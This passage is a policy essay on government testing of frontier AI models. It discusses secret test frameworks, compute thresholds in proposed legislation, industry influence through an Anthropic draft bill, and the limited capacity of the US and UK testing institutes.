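**Some test details are too dangerous to publish.** A public set of biological weapons questions could help an attacker, and a public cyber test could reveal which attacks a government can detect. The US government keeps its entire testing framework for frontier models confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to publish the framework.

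Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* notes that the US has no secret tests for car safety or secret methods for approving medicines. A government could publish the definition of each level, the pass mark, the number of runs and each model's result, and still keep the tasks secret. Readers would have to trust the institute's choice of tasks, but they could see whether it treated all companies alike. Dean Ball, a policy commentator quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, warns that classified testing could become a licensing system even if no law creates one.

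**The science is too young.** Semafor's columnist compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which needed decades of research and regulation to become safe. A standard written too early could fix the wrong measurement in place. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has this weakness. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that definition could change only with Congress's approval, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer could match a model at that threshold with about a ninth of the operations, and the law wouldn't cover the new model.

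This is a good reason to keep test scores and computing limits out of legislation, but it doesn't rule out a common scale. A law could define the harm it aims to prevent and let a technical body update the tests, giving each update a version number and rescoring older models. The scale could also be introduced in some domains before others. A shared cyber test already exists, while a biological floor would currently be little more than a guess.

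**The leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves.** Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slower pace while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Established companies can afford expensive tests that might keep smaller rivals out, though the cost of 50 runs on AISI's network suggests that expense need not be a serious obstacle.

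A draft bill from Anthropic strengthens the objection. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the government could block a model only where very serious harm was both foreseeable and imminent. The draft sets the bar at damage above $1 billion, or more than 50 people dead or severely injured. Officials would have to ask a federal judge for the order. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which is in tension with Amodei's later call to let states go further in most areas.

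If the draft counts only single incidents, as California's law does, it might never apply to the millions of smaller crimes that account for most of the harm in the cyber calculation above. A company that helps choose the unit of harm can therefore affect the outcome as much as one that chooses the limit.

Developers still have to take part, because they know their models best and control access to them. They could propose tests and thresholds, and a public body could make the final choice. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, quoted by thezvi, would make government evaluations mandatory for the most capable models but would not let the government's testing centre approve or block a release. That arrangement would be enough for a common label. Deciding what happens to a labelled model is a separate power, which another authority could hold.

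The US testing centre is poorly placed to do even the first job. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes an office with $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no recent publications, whose staff were recently asked to report informally to the White House. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to act on its findings. The UK's AISI has several times the budget and publishes results for models from competing companies, but it has no direct regulatory powers either and depends on American developers for early access to most of the models it would have to grade.
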